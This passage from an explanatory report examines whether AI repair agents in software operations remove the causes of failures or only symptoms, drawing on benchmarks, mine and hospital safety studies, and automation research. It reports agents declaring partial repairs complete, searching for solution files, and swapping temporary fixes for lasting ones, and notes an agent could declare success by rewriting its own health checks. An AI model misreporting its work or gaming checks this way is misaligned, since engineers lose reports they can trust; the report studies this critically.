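Much of the apparent effect came from mine size, since a mine where people work more hours has more incidents of every kind. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for this, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but events that hurt nobody still did. They found no fixed ratio, and the shape of the triangle depended on how they classified injuries. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also concluded, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths at a mine the next year.

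Harmless events were probably better predictors than injuries because of the reporting rules. American mines have to report an event without injuries only if it is of a dangerous kind, such as a fire, an explosion or an unplanned roof fall. About three quarters of these events were falls of rock from a roof or working face, and Yorio and Moore point out that any of them could easily have killed someone. They speculate that such events share causes with fatal accidents. A roof fall that hits nobody is better evidence of whether the roof will hold than a more harmful event such as a twisted ankle.

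The study is about prediction, and bad management could cause both more roof falls and more deaths at a mine without one leading to the other. Yorio and Moore still expect that a mine with fewer small incidents would have fewer deaths, though they can't say how many fewer. Their results count against treating all small failures alike, as a company would if it ranked its agent's repairs only by how many there were of each kind.

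### Which of an agent's repairs are warnings

No published study appears to have measured which repairs by agents precede outages, so judging which ones are warnings means drawing on the evidence from memory chips and mines. A repair is more likely to be a warning if the fault can get worse or can affect many machines at once. The payment service's memory leak can do both. Restarting one copy is harmless while others carry the traffic, but every copy runs the same release, and on a busy day they could all run out of memory within minutes of each other. Disks that keep filling up and databases that need more and more retries probably belong in this group too.

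Other repairs correct largely random faults, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If a cloud provider shuts down one machine and the agent moves the work to another, the organization can learn little from the event about future outages. It would learn more if several such shutdowns happened within an hour.

Facebook's network had both sorts of repair before language-model agents existed. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* reports that in April 2018, repair software fixed 99.7 percent of faults in the switches that connect racks of servers. In half of all its repairs, the software turned an unresponsive port off and on again. For a faulty fan, which can lead to overheating, it instead collected the details and called a technician.

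Some large failures happen without smaller ones first. In January 2012 a software upgrade caused one of Facebook's main network devices to send all its traffic along a single path, and the overload took down a data center. Facebook's account includes no earlier, smaller failure that an agent could have repaired or reported. The outage resembles the memory failures on the Whitley machines that came without a corrected error. Companies have to prevent such outages by other means, such as testing changes before release.

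A company could find out which of its repairs are warning signs of larger failures by matching its repair log with its incident reports. In an invented example, a company runs 200 services for a year, or 2,400 service-months, and has 24 outages, with no more than one per service in any month.

| Repairs earlier in the month | Service-months | Outages | Chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 6 | 0.3% |
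| Restart for a memory leak | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Any other repair | 500 | 6 | 1.2% |

Repairs of all kinds came before 18 of the 24 outages, but 97 percent of the months with repairs had no outage, much like the false alarms at Google. Leaks account for half the outages but only a sixth of the months with repairs, so engineers should start with leaks. The company would also have to compare services of similar size and traffic, because busy services probably have more repairs and more outages, just as mines with more working hours had more incidents of every kind.

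The agent's successful repairs make this comparison harder. Administrators of the Barcelona supercomputer retired 51 memory modules that seemed close to failing. Boixaderas and colleagues had to exclude the events before those retirements from their analysis because nobody could know whether the modules would have failed. Every successful restart creates the same problem, since it prevents the outage that would have shown how dangerous the leak was. A team could avoid this problem by running a test copy of the payment service on recorded traffic, without restarts, to see what happens when the memory fills up.

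## Whether agents remove causes or only symptoms

Once a company knows which of its agent's repairs are warnings, a person or the agent has to find and remove the causes. If the agent corrects the payment service's code so that the leak never returns, it has done second-order problem solving by itself, and it matters much less whether the payments team hears about the leak. The more reliably agents do this, the weaker the signal view becomes, at least for causes that an agent can reach.

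Restoring a service is poor evidence that an agent can remove the cause of a failure. The agent may not know what was wrong, and even if it names the cause correctly, it may fail to remove it.

### Tests of diagnosis and repair

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on repairs. They built 20 tasks from their own workplace chat system and two open-source business applications. In each task, they ran the service under simulated traffic, planted one or more faults, such as a connection pool that was too small, and gave the agent an hour to repair it. When the agent declared the repair finished, a program measured the service under fresh traffic for three minutes. To see whether the repair lasted, the program also restarted the affected part or set off the fault's trigger again. It then checked that the agent had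 changed nothing outside its permissions.

GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64.3 percent of attempts at its second-highest reasoning setting and averaging 59 percent across all settings. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54 percent, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.

Agents still leave many repairs unfinished. In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the repair was in place when the agent declared it finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. On tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the repair in 595 attempts and declared it complete in 549 of them. An engineer who read only those declarations would have closed the incident. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate of eight models only from 39.2 to 43.8 percent, while the cost of an attempt more than doubled.

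Fu and colleagues did not grade whether agents could name the cause, because their automatic checks of the wording proved unreliable. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) graded both diagnosis and repair, though with older models. For each of 90 problems, an agent first submitted a written diagnosis and then attempted a repair, which counted if the fault was gone and the service was healthy. Stratus, an agent built for this work, repaired 78.5 percent of the problems when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 54.8 percent of its runs had both a correct diagnosis and a successful repair. So in nearly a quarter of its runs, it removed the fault after submitting a wrong diagnosis.

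Some agents worked out a better explanation when their first attempt failed. Others matched a familiar symptom with an action that often works. The fault disappears either way, but if the company files the original diagnosis, its records will show the wrong cause, which may mislead anyone who later searches them for patterns.

Agents also sometimes identify a cause but fail to remove it. Fu and colleagues cite a study, R2Act, in which agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5 to 62 percent of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

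Both of the tests above presented one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about sixty faults over an hour, with up to eleven active at once, and called the agent every two minutes. The best agent linked alerts to 77.5 percent of the faults, and for 49.1 percent it identified both the responsible service and the faulty code or setting. No AI agent repaired more than 2.3 percent of the faults while they were active. The conditions were harsh, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes and the agents ran on cheaper models. In shorter runs with five faults, one agent handled 16.7 percent of them from start to finish.

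As faults piled up, these agents filed more reports. One went from about four incident reports per turn to more than 35, but still rarely changed the system. The nurses Tucker and Edmondson studied, by contrast, fixed problems and reported few of them. The problems the agents reported could also go unnoticed, because no engineer could read 35 reports every two minutes.

The table gives the best result by any AI agent on each measure, so the two figures in a row may come from different agents.

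| Study | Named the cause | Repaired the fault | What counted as a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 72.6% | 78.5% | Fault gone and service healthy |
| Fu and colleagues | Not graded | 64.3% | Service healthy under traffic, change lasting, nothing else harmed |
| Tian and colleagues | 49.1% | 2.3% | Service recovered before the fault's scheduled end |

In all three studies, the researchers knew the cause of each failure because they had planted it, and an agent succeeded by removing it. The code faults in SRE-Marathon come closest to real life, because each passes the service's automated tests and goes out through the normal release process. An agent gets full credit for rolling such a release back. A company would still want to know why its tests had missed the fault, but none of the three studies measures whether an agent can find that out, so even a perfect score would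 be evidence only about immediate causes.

Finding the service where a fault began is also easier than explaining how the fault spread. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 5,000 diagnosis runs in which agents had to do both. Even when agents found the right service, they had trouble reconstructing the fault's path. In one failed run, the agent reached the faulty service but never looked at its measurements, and then blamed the service that showed the symptom. A prototype that checks an agent's reasoning against the evidence raised the share of correct answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so diagnosis can improve without a better model.

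Automatic scoring can hide the difference between a symptom and its cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes an incident in which a configuration change in a load balancer stopped users from uploading files. A model's answer correctly described the failed uploads but attributed them to a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. It still scored well because it shared many words with the correct answer. A manager who skims incident reports could also mistake an accurate description of the symptom for a correct diagnosis.

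### Symptoms that look like causes

Alex Palcuie, an Anthropic engineer who helps keep Claude running, described a similar error in his 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. Claude's servers keep intermediate results in a cache so they don't have to process a whole conversation again for every new word. If the servers lose the cache, they have to redo a lot of work. On Palcuie's graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles when errors appear. Each time he asked Claude what had happened, it answered that demand had risen and more servers would solve the problem. He had corrected it six or seven times.

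More servers might well stop the errors by absorbing the extra work. The alert would clear, and the company would pay for the added capacity while its cache kept failing. Palcuie said a note in Claude's instructions handles this case, but he expected Claude to confuse correlation with causation in others. He also thought a new colleague would immediately believe the capacity explanation, so a wrong diagnosis can go uncorrected and also mislead people.

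An average success rate understates the damage from repeated mistakes like this. If an agent had an independent 64 percent chance of removing a cause each time the fault occurred, fewer than one cause in a hundred would remain after five occurrences. But if the agent misreads a particular fault the same way every time, it will never remove that fault's cause, even if it removes most others.

Palcuie also described a case in which Claude looked well beyond the symptom. On New Year's Eve, server errors rose on one of Anthropic's models. Claude traced them to requests with exactly 22 images, sent by about 200 accounts. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have looked only at the errors and passed them to another team as a bug.

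One difference between the cases may be that Claude could check each guess in the fraud case with another database query, whereas in the cache case it was interpreting a graph on which two lines rose together. Both accounts are from early 2026 or before, and newer models may do better, but *Incident-Arena* doesn't test for this mistake specifically.

Code changes can go wrong in a similar way. On DevOps Paradox, Darin Pope gave the example of an agent that only adds a check for a missing value. Suppose a payment service crashes because a payment record has no currency. An agent adds a line that assumes dollars whenever the currency is missing. The crashes stop, but a customer in Norway pays 500 dollars for something that costs 500 kroner, roughly ten times too much.

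Adding a check that prevents the crash when a record lacks a currency can be worse than a restart, because after a restart the crash can happen again and give someone another chance to find the cause. With the check, the program produces wrong data instead of crashing, and this may go unnoticed until customers complain. The check is sometimes the right repair because the currency is optional, but to know that, the agent has to find out where the record came from and whether it should ever lack one.

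Pope's example illustrates a worry but doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The nearest figure comes from a study, cited by Fu and colleagues, of a widely used coding test called SWE-bench. It found that 7.8 percent of all patches were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' own tests. Those patches include mistakes of every kind, so the share that hide errors is probably smaller.

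Newer models still take shortcuts. Fu and colleagues had an AI judge review the attempts in their test, and it flagged suspicious behavior by all the models. The behavior ranged from searching for solution files, which mostly didn't affect the result, to deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting repair. Different AI judges sometimes disagreed about these cases, so the counts are rough.

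Human review could catch some of this. Nawaz Dhandala, the founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, said on the same podcast as Pope that he would now let an agent take the first alert at night, which he would not have done six months earlier. He still wants a person to approve changes to production. Their review helps only if they ask why the currency was missing, and it is easy to skip that question at three in the morning when a one-line change stops the crashes.

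### When the agent stops

If an agent's task ends when the alert clears, the task doesn't require it to find the cause. The ITBench test counted an incident as mitigated once its alert cleared. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that only restarts components can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. In their own later test, restart commands made up between 29 and 40 percent of the changes by two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

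Other signals of success can also mislead an agent. *InfraBench* (2026) includes a real incident from a university computing center. After the center rebuilt a server, the server's new identity no longer matched its entry in a central registry, and users couldn't reach their data. Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and stopped without checking the keys behind that status. Stronger agents got the data flowing again but left the incident marked as open, so the work was unfinished by the operators' standard.

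Even agents that make the right repair have trouble knowing when to stop. In *Incident-Arena*, agents carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of those attempts still failed. In about half of the failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered, often because the fault had left a backlog or damaged records. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing settings after fixing the fault.

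Agents therefore need a better way to check whether the work is done, and telling them to work longer would not be enough. On eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, agents that stopped within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that took at least five minutes to stop.

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair agent that can stop only when none of a set of small monitoring programs reports a problem. A separate agent writes the basic health checks from a person's definition of a healthy application, and the repair agent cannot redefine them to declare success early. Some of the programs check directly for a cause. For example, one reports any service that refers to a missing configuration object, so restarting the service won't clear the report.

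A similar rule could lead an agent to the payment service's leak. The table shows the least an agent would have to do under four rules.

| The agent may stop when | Least it has to do about the leak |
|---|---|
| The memory alert clears | Restart the service |
| The service stays healthy for three minutes | Restart the service |
| Memory use is no longer climbing six hours later | Return to the previous release |
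| A month of new releases passes without a leak | Correct the code |

The last two rules take too long to apply during an outage, when customers need the service back. A company could let the agent close the incident once the service recovers, then open a second task for the cause, with a stricter rule for closing it.

### What agents learn from past incidents

An agent that misses a cause the first time might find it later if it remembers earlier incidents. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that investigates incidents but leaves mitigation to engineers. The system starts from several thousand human-reviewed incidents. Software summarizes each one as a pattern of symptoms, cause and distinguishing evidence, and the engineers who own each service add their own diagnostic checks. After a new incident, the system compares its investigation with the engineers'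 conclusion. Recurring gaps between the two lead to proposed updates, which take effect only after a replay, quality checks and the service owner's approval.

Diviner found the exact cause in 45 percent of scored cases and gave engineers a useful direction in 60 percent. Incidents handled with its help took about 52 percent less time from detection to mitigation than those handled without it. That comparison was observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

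In one class of incidents, servers suddenly rejected many requests. Ghosh and colleagues report that after several rounds of updates, Diviner traced later cases to their source within minutes. They also found it useful to carry over how engineers had investigated an earlier case, rather than its cause, because the cause might be different next time. This is a sensible precaution against the problem Palcuie describes, in which one familiar explanation displaces the others.

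Here, Meta mainly learned how to diagnose incidents that kept happening. In Argyris's terms this is single-loop learning, because the company got better at mitigating incidents quickly without questioning that goal. Human review may also help prevent incidents, a benefit that the time savings don't measure, because a service owner who has to approve an update hears about the incident behind it and can address the cause. An agent that updated its own memory would not give the owner that opportunity.

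*SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes a system for Microsoft's cloud databases that learned from more than 1,300 incidents over a year. The system stores them as a graph with over 10,000 entries. Some links connect a problem to the problems it causes, and others connect an action to the problem it resolves. Engineers can correct the graph, and their corrections affect the next investigation. In a test on 61 other incidents, the system reached a mitigation in more than 90 percent.

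The graph will probably treat a habitual restart as the solution, as the reference answers for Google's AI Operator do. But it could also help with prevention, because an engineer could look for the problem with the most links to other problems and start there.

Li and colleagues built an agent that writes instructions for itself after each incident it resolves. People can read and edit these instructions, which cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52 percent across 11 applications. The result can't be evidence that the agent prevents faults, because the researchers had to make the faults recur to measure the time saved.

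### Whether an agent could do double-loop learning

Some causes of failure are goals people set. Suppose the payments company's managers want two releases a week from every team. A proper load test, which checks how a new release handles heavy traffic, takes three days, so the payments team usually skips it. Over 24 weeks the team makes 48 releases. Customer traffic stays the same, but each release needs on average 2 percent more computing power than the one before, and the service grows from 20 servers to 52. About every two weeks, the service runs short of capacity on a busy evening, and the agent adds servers.

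Adding servers is a mitigation. An agent could go further and fix a slow database query in the latest release, which would remove one cause. A compulsory load test would prevent more of these faults, but the team can't run a three-day test before every release and still release twice in a working week. All of this is single-loop learning, because the release target stays the same. Double-loop learning would begin if the managers reconsidered whether that target was a good one.

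To connect the faults with the target, an agent would need the incident log, the release history, the load-test records and the target itself, which may exist only in a presentation. Suppose it has all of these and finds that 11 of the 36 untested releases led to a capacity fault, compared with one of the 12 tested ones. If the test made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence. A cause so far from the fault produces few cases to compare, even in half a year. The agent would need records from other teams, or it could propose an experiment in which a few teams work without the target for three months.

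No test described here includes a cause of this kind, so whether agents could find one is uncertain. The fraud case is encouraging because Claude traced a software error to a business problem that belonged to another team. The *SREGym* results are less encouraging, because some of the failures come from two conditions together, such as overly aggressive retry settings and a brief shortage of computing power, and no agent identified both.

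An agent's records also limit which causes it can find. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026), a conceptual paper, distinguishes failures that an organization can explain with factors it already considers from failures that require a new factor. The organization can respond to the first kind by adjusting a threshold, but the second kind requires it to change how it describes the problem. For example, an agent that records only traffic, capacity and software versions can learn to add servers earlier, but it can't connect the faults with skipped load tests until it records which releases skipped them. Microsoft's incident graph would have the same gap if engineers never mentioned the release target in their tickets.

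Even an agent that found the connection should not have the authority to change the target. The managers may have set it because customers were leaving for a competitor with newer features. The number of outages worth accepting for faster releases depends on what the company values, and the managers have to answer for that choice. Keeping goals out of an agent's control is also safer, because the agent that Li and colleagues built could declare a broken service healthy if it could rewrite its health checks. An agent can question a goal and gather evidence against it, but the organization completes the double loop only when people with authority over the goal change it.

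Li and Zhao warn that lasting records of who failed can discourage the honesty that makes the records useful. If the agent's report named the teams that skip load tests, some might start recording tests they hadn't run. The report could instead give totals for the whole company. It would also have to go to the managers who set the target, because the payments team has no power to remove the cause. If only that team received the report, the managers still wouldn't know about the repairs.

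## Whether people learn from repairs they did not make

The right managers can receive a report and still change nothing. Even if they act on it, engineers who only read about repairs may understand the system less well than engineers who used to make them. Most of the evidence on whether organizations act on reports comes from hospitals, because hospitals have collected reports for decades. There is less evidence on understanding, and it comes mainly from industrial plants and aircraft.

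### What happens to hospital reports

*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined cases of harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. Hospitals had recorded only half of the cases, often because they defined harm narrowly. Most of the recorded cases led to no change. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had recorded 94 cases, 48 of which came with enough information for further analysis. They investigated 17 and made changes after 11.

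An agent that logs every repair would close the gap in recording failures but not the gap in acting on them. In 2012, HHS OIG found that incident reporting systems captured only 14 percent of harm events. The later figure of one half also counts harm detected in other ways, so the rise may be partly a matter of definition. Few changes followed in either case.

England has collected reports on a much larger scale. Its national healthcare reporting system had received more than 4 million since 2003, according to the 2018 commentary *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*. The equivalent US system for aviation, which is 27 years older, held about 1.25 million. Yet the commentary cites long-term studies that found little evidence that care had become safer.

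In *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed the research and found that incident reporting had improved some processes of care. But they found little evidence that it detects hazards better than other methods, or that it leads to double-loop learning. They suggest that reporting could work better if clinical teams ran it themselves, with explicit criteria for what counts as an incident.

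In *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals*, Uibu, Põlluste and colleagues (2023) examined 1,973 reports from two hospitals and found a planned improvement action in 83 percent of them. A planned action may never happen or may not address the cause. *Analysis of incident reports in information systems for patient safety management* covers serious incidents and deaths, and most of the analyses in it contained no improvement action. Actions aimed at staff were generally informal guidance.

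Poor reports are part of the problem. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which only 32 to 65 percent of hospital reports contained anything useful about the conditions behind an incident. Agents could probably write more useful reports, because they can attach logs and measurements. But a hospital would still need somebody with the time and authority to act on them.

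### An experiment in asking for more problems

Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested a popular program in which senior managers visit hospital wards to hear about problems and help solve them. They selected 92 US hospitals at random, then randomly chose 24 of them to run the program for 18 months from January 2005.

Four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief nurse, each spent 30 minutes to two hours in the same work area, watching different people or processes. They also held a meeting where staff could raise safety concerns. Managers and staff then decided what to do about the problems, and the program encouraged managers to tell staff what had changed. A full round took about three months.

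Twenty hospitals completed the program and identified 1,245 problems. Nurses in these hospitals and in 48 control hospitals rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that quality and safety were improving, both before and after the program. Average ratings fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the areas that ran the program and stayed at 3.8 in comparable areas elsewhere. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, Tucker and Singer estimated that the program lowered ratings by 0.17 points.

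The managers visited 91 percent of the areas, and an average area identified 19 problems and acted on 11. Tucker and Singer suspect that the damage came from asking for concerns and then not dealing with enough of them. In one emergency department, staff complained of long waits for laboratory results and other delays. The manager spent an entire meeting having staff rank the problems, but the department solved none. At another hospital, nurses said the medication room was too small for two people. Senior managers worked out with the staff how to move it to a larger space, and that unit was among the most improved.

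Ratings rose more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, and where senior managers took responsibility for more of the problems. Solving the problems staff had scored as most severe and frequent made no measurable difference. Tucker and Singer therefore advise organizations to act on problems they already know about instead of collecting more reports.

The advice rests on weaker evidence than the main result. Only 24 work areas in eight hospitals had ranked their problems, and they chose their own approach, so the areas that solved easy problems may have differed from the rest in other ways. The study also relied on ratings, which are opinions, because the hospitals refused to share their data on safety incidents. Nurses who had just spent months listing problems may have given lower ratings even if their wards were no worse.

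An agent's reports are less likely to disappoint anyone, because nobody has asked the engineers for their ideas and then ignored them. The shortage of time to solve problems applies more directly to these reports. Suppose a team has 40 hours a month for removing the causes of failures. Reading and ranking a report takes half an hour, and removing a cause takes six.

| Reports a month | Hours spent reading | Hours left for causes | Causes removed |
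|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 36 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 44 | 22 | 18 | 3 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If an agent sorted the reports so that each took an engineer only five minutes, the team could read all 80 and still remove five causes. It would remove no more causes than it did with 20 reports, but it could better choose which ones to remove.

Choosing more carefully which causes to fix helps more when some matter much more than others. Tucker and Singer suggest that hospital problems may all be about equally worth fixing, so that searching for the best one wastes effort, and that the same may be true of complex services such as software. But in memory chips and mines, some small failures predicted large ones far better than others did, which suggests that technical faults differ more in importance. A software team therefore probably gains more from ranking its faults than a hospital ward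 does, as long as the ranking leaves enough time to correct some.

*The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, another 2018 commentary, observes that staff who get no feedback become discouraged from reporting. In hospitals, this also limits the number of reports, though unintentionally. An agent will keep opening tickets whether or not anyone reads them, so a backlog can grow much larger.

Seferian and colleagues propose concentrating on one problem at a time. In their SAFE Loop, which builds on a hospital's existing reporting system, a nursing unit chooses one type of medication error, and its nurses make an effort to report it for a set period. Investigators then interview the nurses, and unit leaders receive a plan for reducing the error, which they share with the nurses. Early tests at a Los Angeles hospital showed that nurses liked the approach and could carry it out, and a randomized trial in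 20 units was to test whether it works. A software team could similarly choose one recurring repair to investigate properly each quarter, while the agent only counts the others.

### Incident reports written by machines

An agent that repairs a failure can also write the incident report. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, argues against having language models write these reports in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), a post on his blog Surfing Complexity. People often discover that they don't understand something only when they try to explain it in writing. If a language model writes the explanation, nobody has to check whether it fits the evidence.

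The model may invent a connection between two systems or miss one that mattered, and it won't interview the people involved. Readers who don't know the details will find its report plausible. Whoever asked for the report wanted to save effort, so they are unlikely to check it carefully.

Hochstein considers using a model to write incident reports more dangerous than using one to write code or diagnose a fault. Engineers test code and can see whether a diagnosis helps to end the incident, but they have no obvious way to tell that a report is wrong. His point about reports holds, but ending the incident is a weaker test of a diagnosis than he suggests, since the agent Stratus removed the fault after a wrong diagnosis in nearly a quarter of its runs.

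Suppose all copies of the payment service crash within ten minutes of each other, and an agent reports that the leak used up their memory. This sounds right because everyone knows about the leak. But an engineer who had to explain the crash in writing might remember that the agent had restarted the copies on different nights. If each copy takes three days to run out of memory, they should have crashed at different times, so something else must have happened too, such as a burst of unusual requests.

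*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the accuracy of AI-written incident summaries. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, summarized 50 security incidents at Google, and analysts compared its summaries with the ones people had written at the time. The analysts preferred the human summary in 61 percent of comparisons. They found that the model's summary left out important details in 35 percent and contained factual errors in 42 percent.

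The results were much better when analysts edited the machine's draft. Two other analysts preferred the edited summaries in 77 percent of comparisons and the original human ones in 11 percent. Newer models would probably make fewer errors on their own. But Hochstein's objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate report, because the engineer would still miss what they would have learned by writing it.

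A Singapore hospital uses a method that keeps some of this thinking. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* (Teo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how supervisors explain aloud what happened and why. A model turns the explanation into a structured draft and marks any missing information, which the supervisor has to fill in. Seventy-five reports written this way were more complete than 75 older ones, and reviewers rated their quality higher, at 4.13 out of 5 compared with 3.61.

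When reviewers saw 60 of the reports again without headings or other formatting, the new ones still explained causes better but were no longer significantly better at synthesis, the part of the work Hochstein most wants people to do. Reviewers couldn't check accuracy, because the system keeps no recordings. Supervisors also chose whether to use the system, so the more diligent ones may have written the new reports. Teo and colleagues did not measure what the supervisors learned or whether patients became safer.

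Hochstein does not object to models gathering the facts for a report, which is slow and tedious. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a Google system that does this for new alerts, focusing on facts that engineers can verify and linking each finding to its source. A company could let an agent assemble the timeline and have an engineer write the explanation.

No company will do this for every restart. If a machine didn't write an account of most small repairs, no one would, and an automatic record is clearly better than nothing. Hochstein's argument matters most for the few failures that deserve a full investigation.

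### Harder cases with less practice

Even engineers who write good reports may know less about a system once they stop repairing it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants where operators supervise automatic controls. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can, but leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators must then do the most difficult work without the practice they used to get from easier work.

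People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Teaching it in a classroom without practical exercises doesn't work well. Operators also have to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge mentions some who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to do this.

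She also reported a concern that later generations of operators would lack the skills that the operators of her day had gained by controlling their plants by hand and still relied on. Her final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper argues from studies of plant operators and pilots, and some of it concerns physical skills such as timing, which on-call engineers hardly need. Its points about knowledge apply better to them. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) applies the argument to software. Kalache, a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, says engineers rely on routine incidents to learn safely how their systems fail. He predicts that as agents take over, the average incident will get shorter but complex ones will take much longer.

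An invented example shows how a company could miss this. Suppose it has 95 routine incidents a month that take 30 minutes each and five difficult ones that take four hours each, for an average of about 41 minutes. Agents then cut the routine ones to five minutes, while engineers who are out of practice need six hours for the difficult ones. The average falls to 23 minutes, even though the difficult incidents take 50% longer. With eight engineers sharing the work, each goes from handling about a dozen incidents a month to fewer than one.

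Kalache gives no data for his prediction, and he works at Rootly, an incident-management company that has helped develop a training simulator. Some routine incidents also teach people little. An engineer who restarts the payment service for the tenth time learns almost nothing, and hospital staff stopped noticing problems they fixed every day.

In another blog post, *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, Hochstein argues that engineers are better prepared for difficult incidents if they understand how the parts of a system interact. They gain little of this understanding from restarts and probably more from investigations, so a company loses more of it by handing investigations to an agent than by handing over restarts.

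### Google's case against preserving manual skills

Papapanagiotou and colleagues take the opposite view, calling it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that don't scale. They say engineers should instead define the limits within which agents work, select the data for testing them and oversee their behavior. Google expects AI to make software development up to four times as fast and wants to hold the cost of operations steady, which it could not do if engineers kept handling incidents by hand for practice.

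Designing safeguards can also teach people about a system. To decide how much traffic an agent may move away from a failing data center, an engineer has to find out how much the other data centers can handle. The engineer probably learns more from this than from doing another restart by hand.

Google's arrangement still depends on people who can handle incidents. AI Operator passes the cases it can't solve to people, and those cases are likely to be difficult. Experts have to verify the answers that Google uses to grade the agent, and somebody has to judge when to use the emergency control that stops all agents. For now, Google can rely on engineers who learned by handling incidents themselves, as the plants Bainbridge described relied on former manual operators. The paper does not explain how their successors will learn to judge an agent's work.

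If agents handled even the hardest incidents better than people, engineers would need fewer repair skills, though they would still need to understand the system well enough to set its goals. In late 2026 the best agent in the *Incident-Arena* test still failed more than a third of its attempts, so companies that give up repair skills now are taking a risk.

### An assistant that asks engineers for knowledge

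D'Antonio and Xie tried to use an agent while keeping engineers involved. Their assistant at AWS has to consult the team's runbook first, and usually posts its initial assessment within a minute. Engineers still resolve the tickets and decide whether to accept its suggested edits to the runbook. D'Antonio and Xie also recommend that every ability the agent has be available to engineers and possible to describe in the runbook.

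The table compares the two parts of the study, with averages calculated from its weekly figures.

| | First 8 weeks: agent assesses tickets | Next 9 weeks: agent also suggests edits |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to resolve a monitoring alarm | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Average time to resolve a customer's ticket | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
| Runbook updates | 28 | 21 |
| Updates per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |
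| Length of runbook at the end | 75,662 words | 81,858 words |

In the first part of D'Antonio and Xie's study, the average time to resolve alarms fell from almost 13 days in the third week to less than one in the eighth. In the second part it rose and fell without a clear trend, so their report that incidents were resolved faster describes only the first part. The study has no comparison group, so even the early improvement could have another cause.

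The runbook grew by a third over the whole study, but engineers updated it less often once the assistant began to suggest edits. The suggestions may not have discouraged them, since the number of tickets also doubled and engineers may already have filled the obvious gaps. By a rough measure, the instructions became slightly less specific, though D'Antonio and Xie doubt that the change means much.

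One incident fits Bainbridge's argument well. An internal software library caused a failure that nobody had documented, and the assistant found only a loosely related page about dependencies. The engineer on call solved the problem by intuition and wrote a runbook page about it. The assistant can use that page next time, but the page exists only because an engineer still had the intuition to solve the problem. The team also said that new members learned procedures faster by watching the assistant's suggestions, but the study did not test how well anyone understood the system.

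### Practice incidents

Bainbridge suggested maintaining operators' skills by letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or by giving them a simulator. Aviation relies heavily on simulators. Kalache notes that modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once in 100,000 hours, so a pilot may never experience a shutdown outside a simulator. US airline captains still have to train or pass a check every six months, with scenarios such as an engine failure during takeoff.

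Practice doesn't guarantee a good response. Kalache describes TransAsia Airways Flight 235, on which one engine lost thrust shortly after takeoff. The plane could have flown on the other engine, but the crew misidentified the problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Airline pilots already rehearse engine failures, so the crash is a weak argument for simulator training, though it shows how little time an unprepared crew has to respond.

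Rootly and its partner Uptime Labs offer a simulator in which an engineer takes charge of an outage at an imaginary online store. The engineer investigates with monitoring tools, coordinates with colleagues played by language models, and deals with the chief executive and customer support. This gives people practice in coordinating a response and working with incomplete information, but it can't teach them much about their own company's systems. Kalache reports no measurements of whether it shortens real incidents.

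A company could make practice more relevant by recreating its own past failures. Researchers already plant faults in running services to test agents, and engineers could attempt the same repairs. The payments team could run a test copy of its service until the memory filled up, then try to find the leak without help. An agent could then explain what it would have done. Kalache thinks such explanations are useful but, like watching tennis, can't replace practice.

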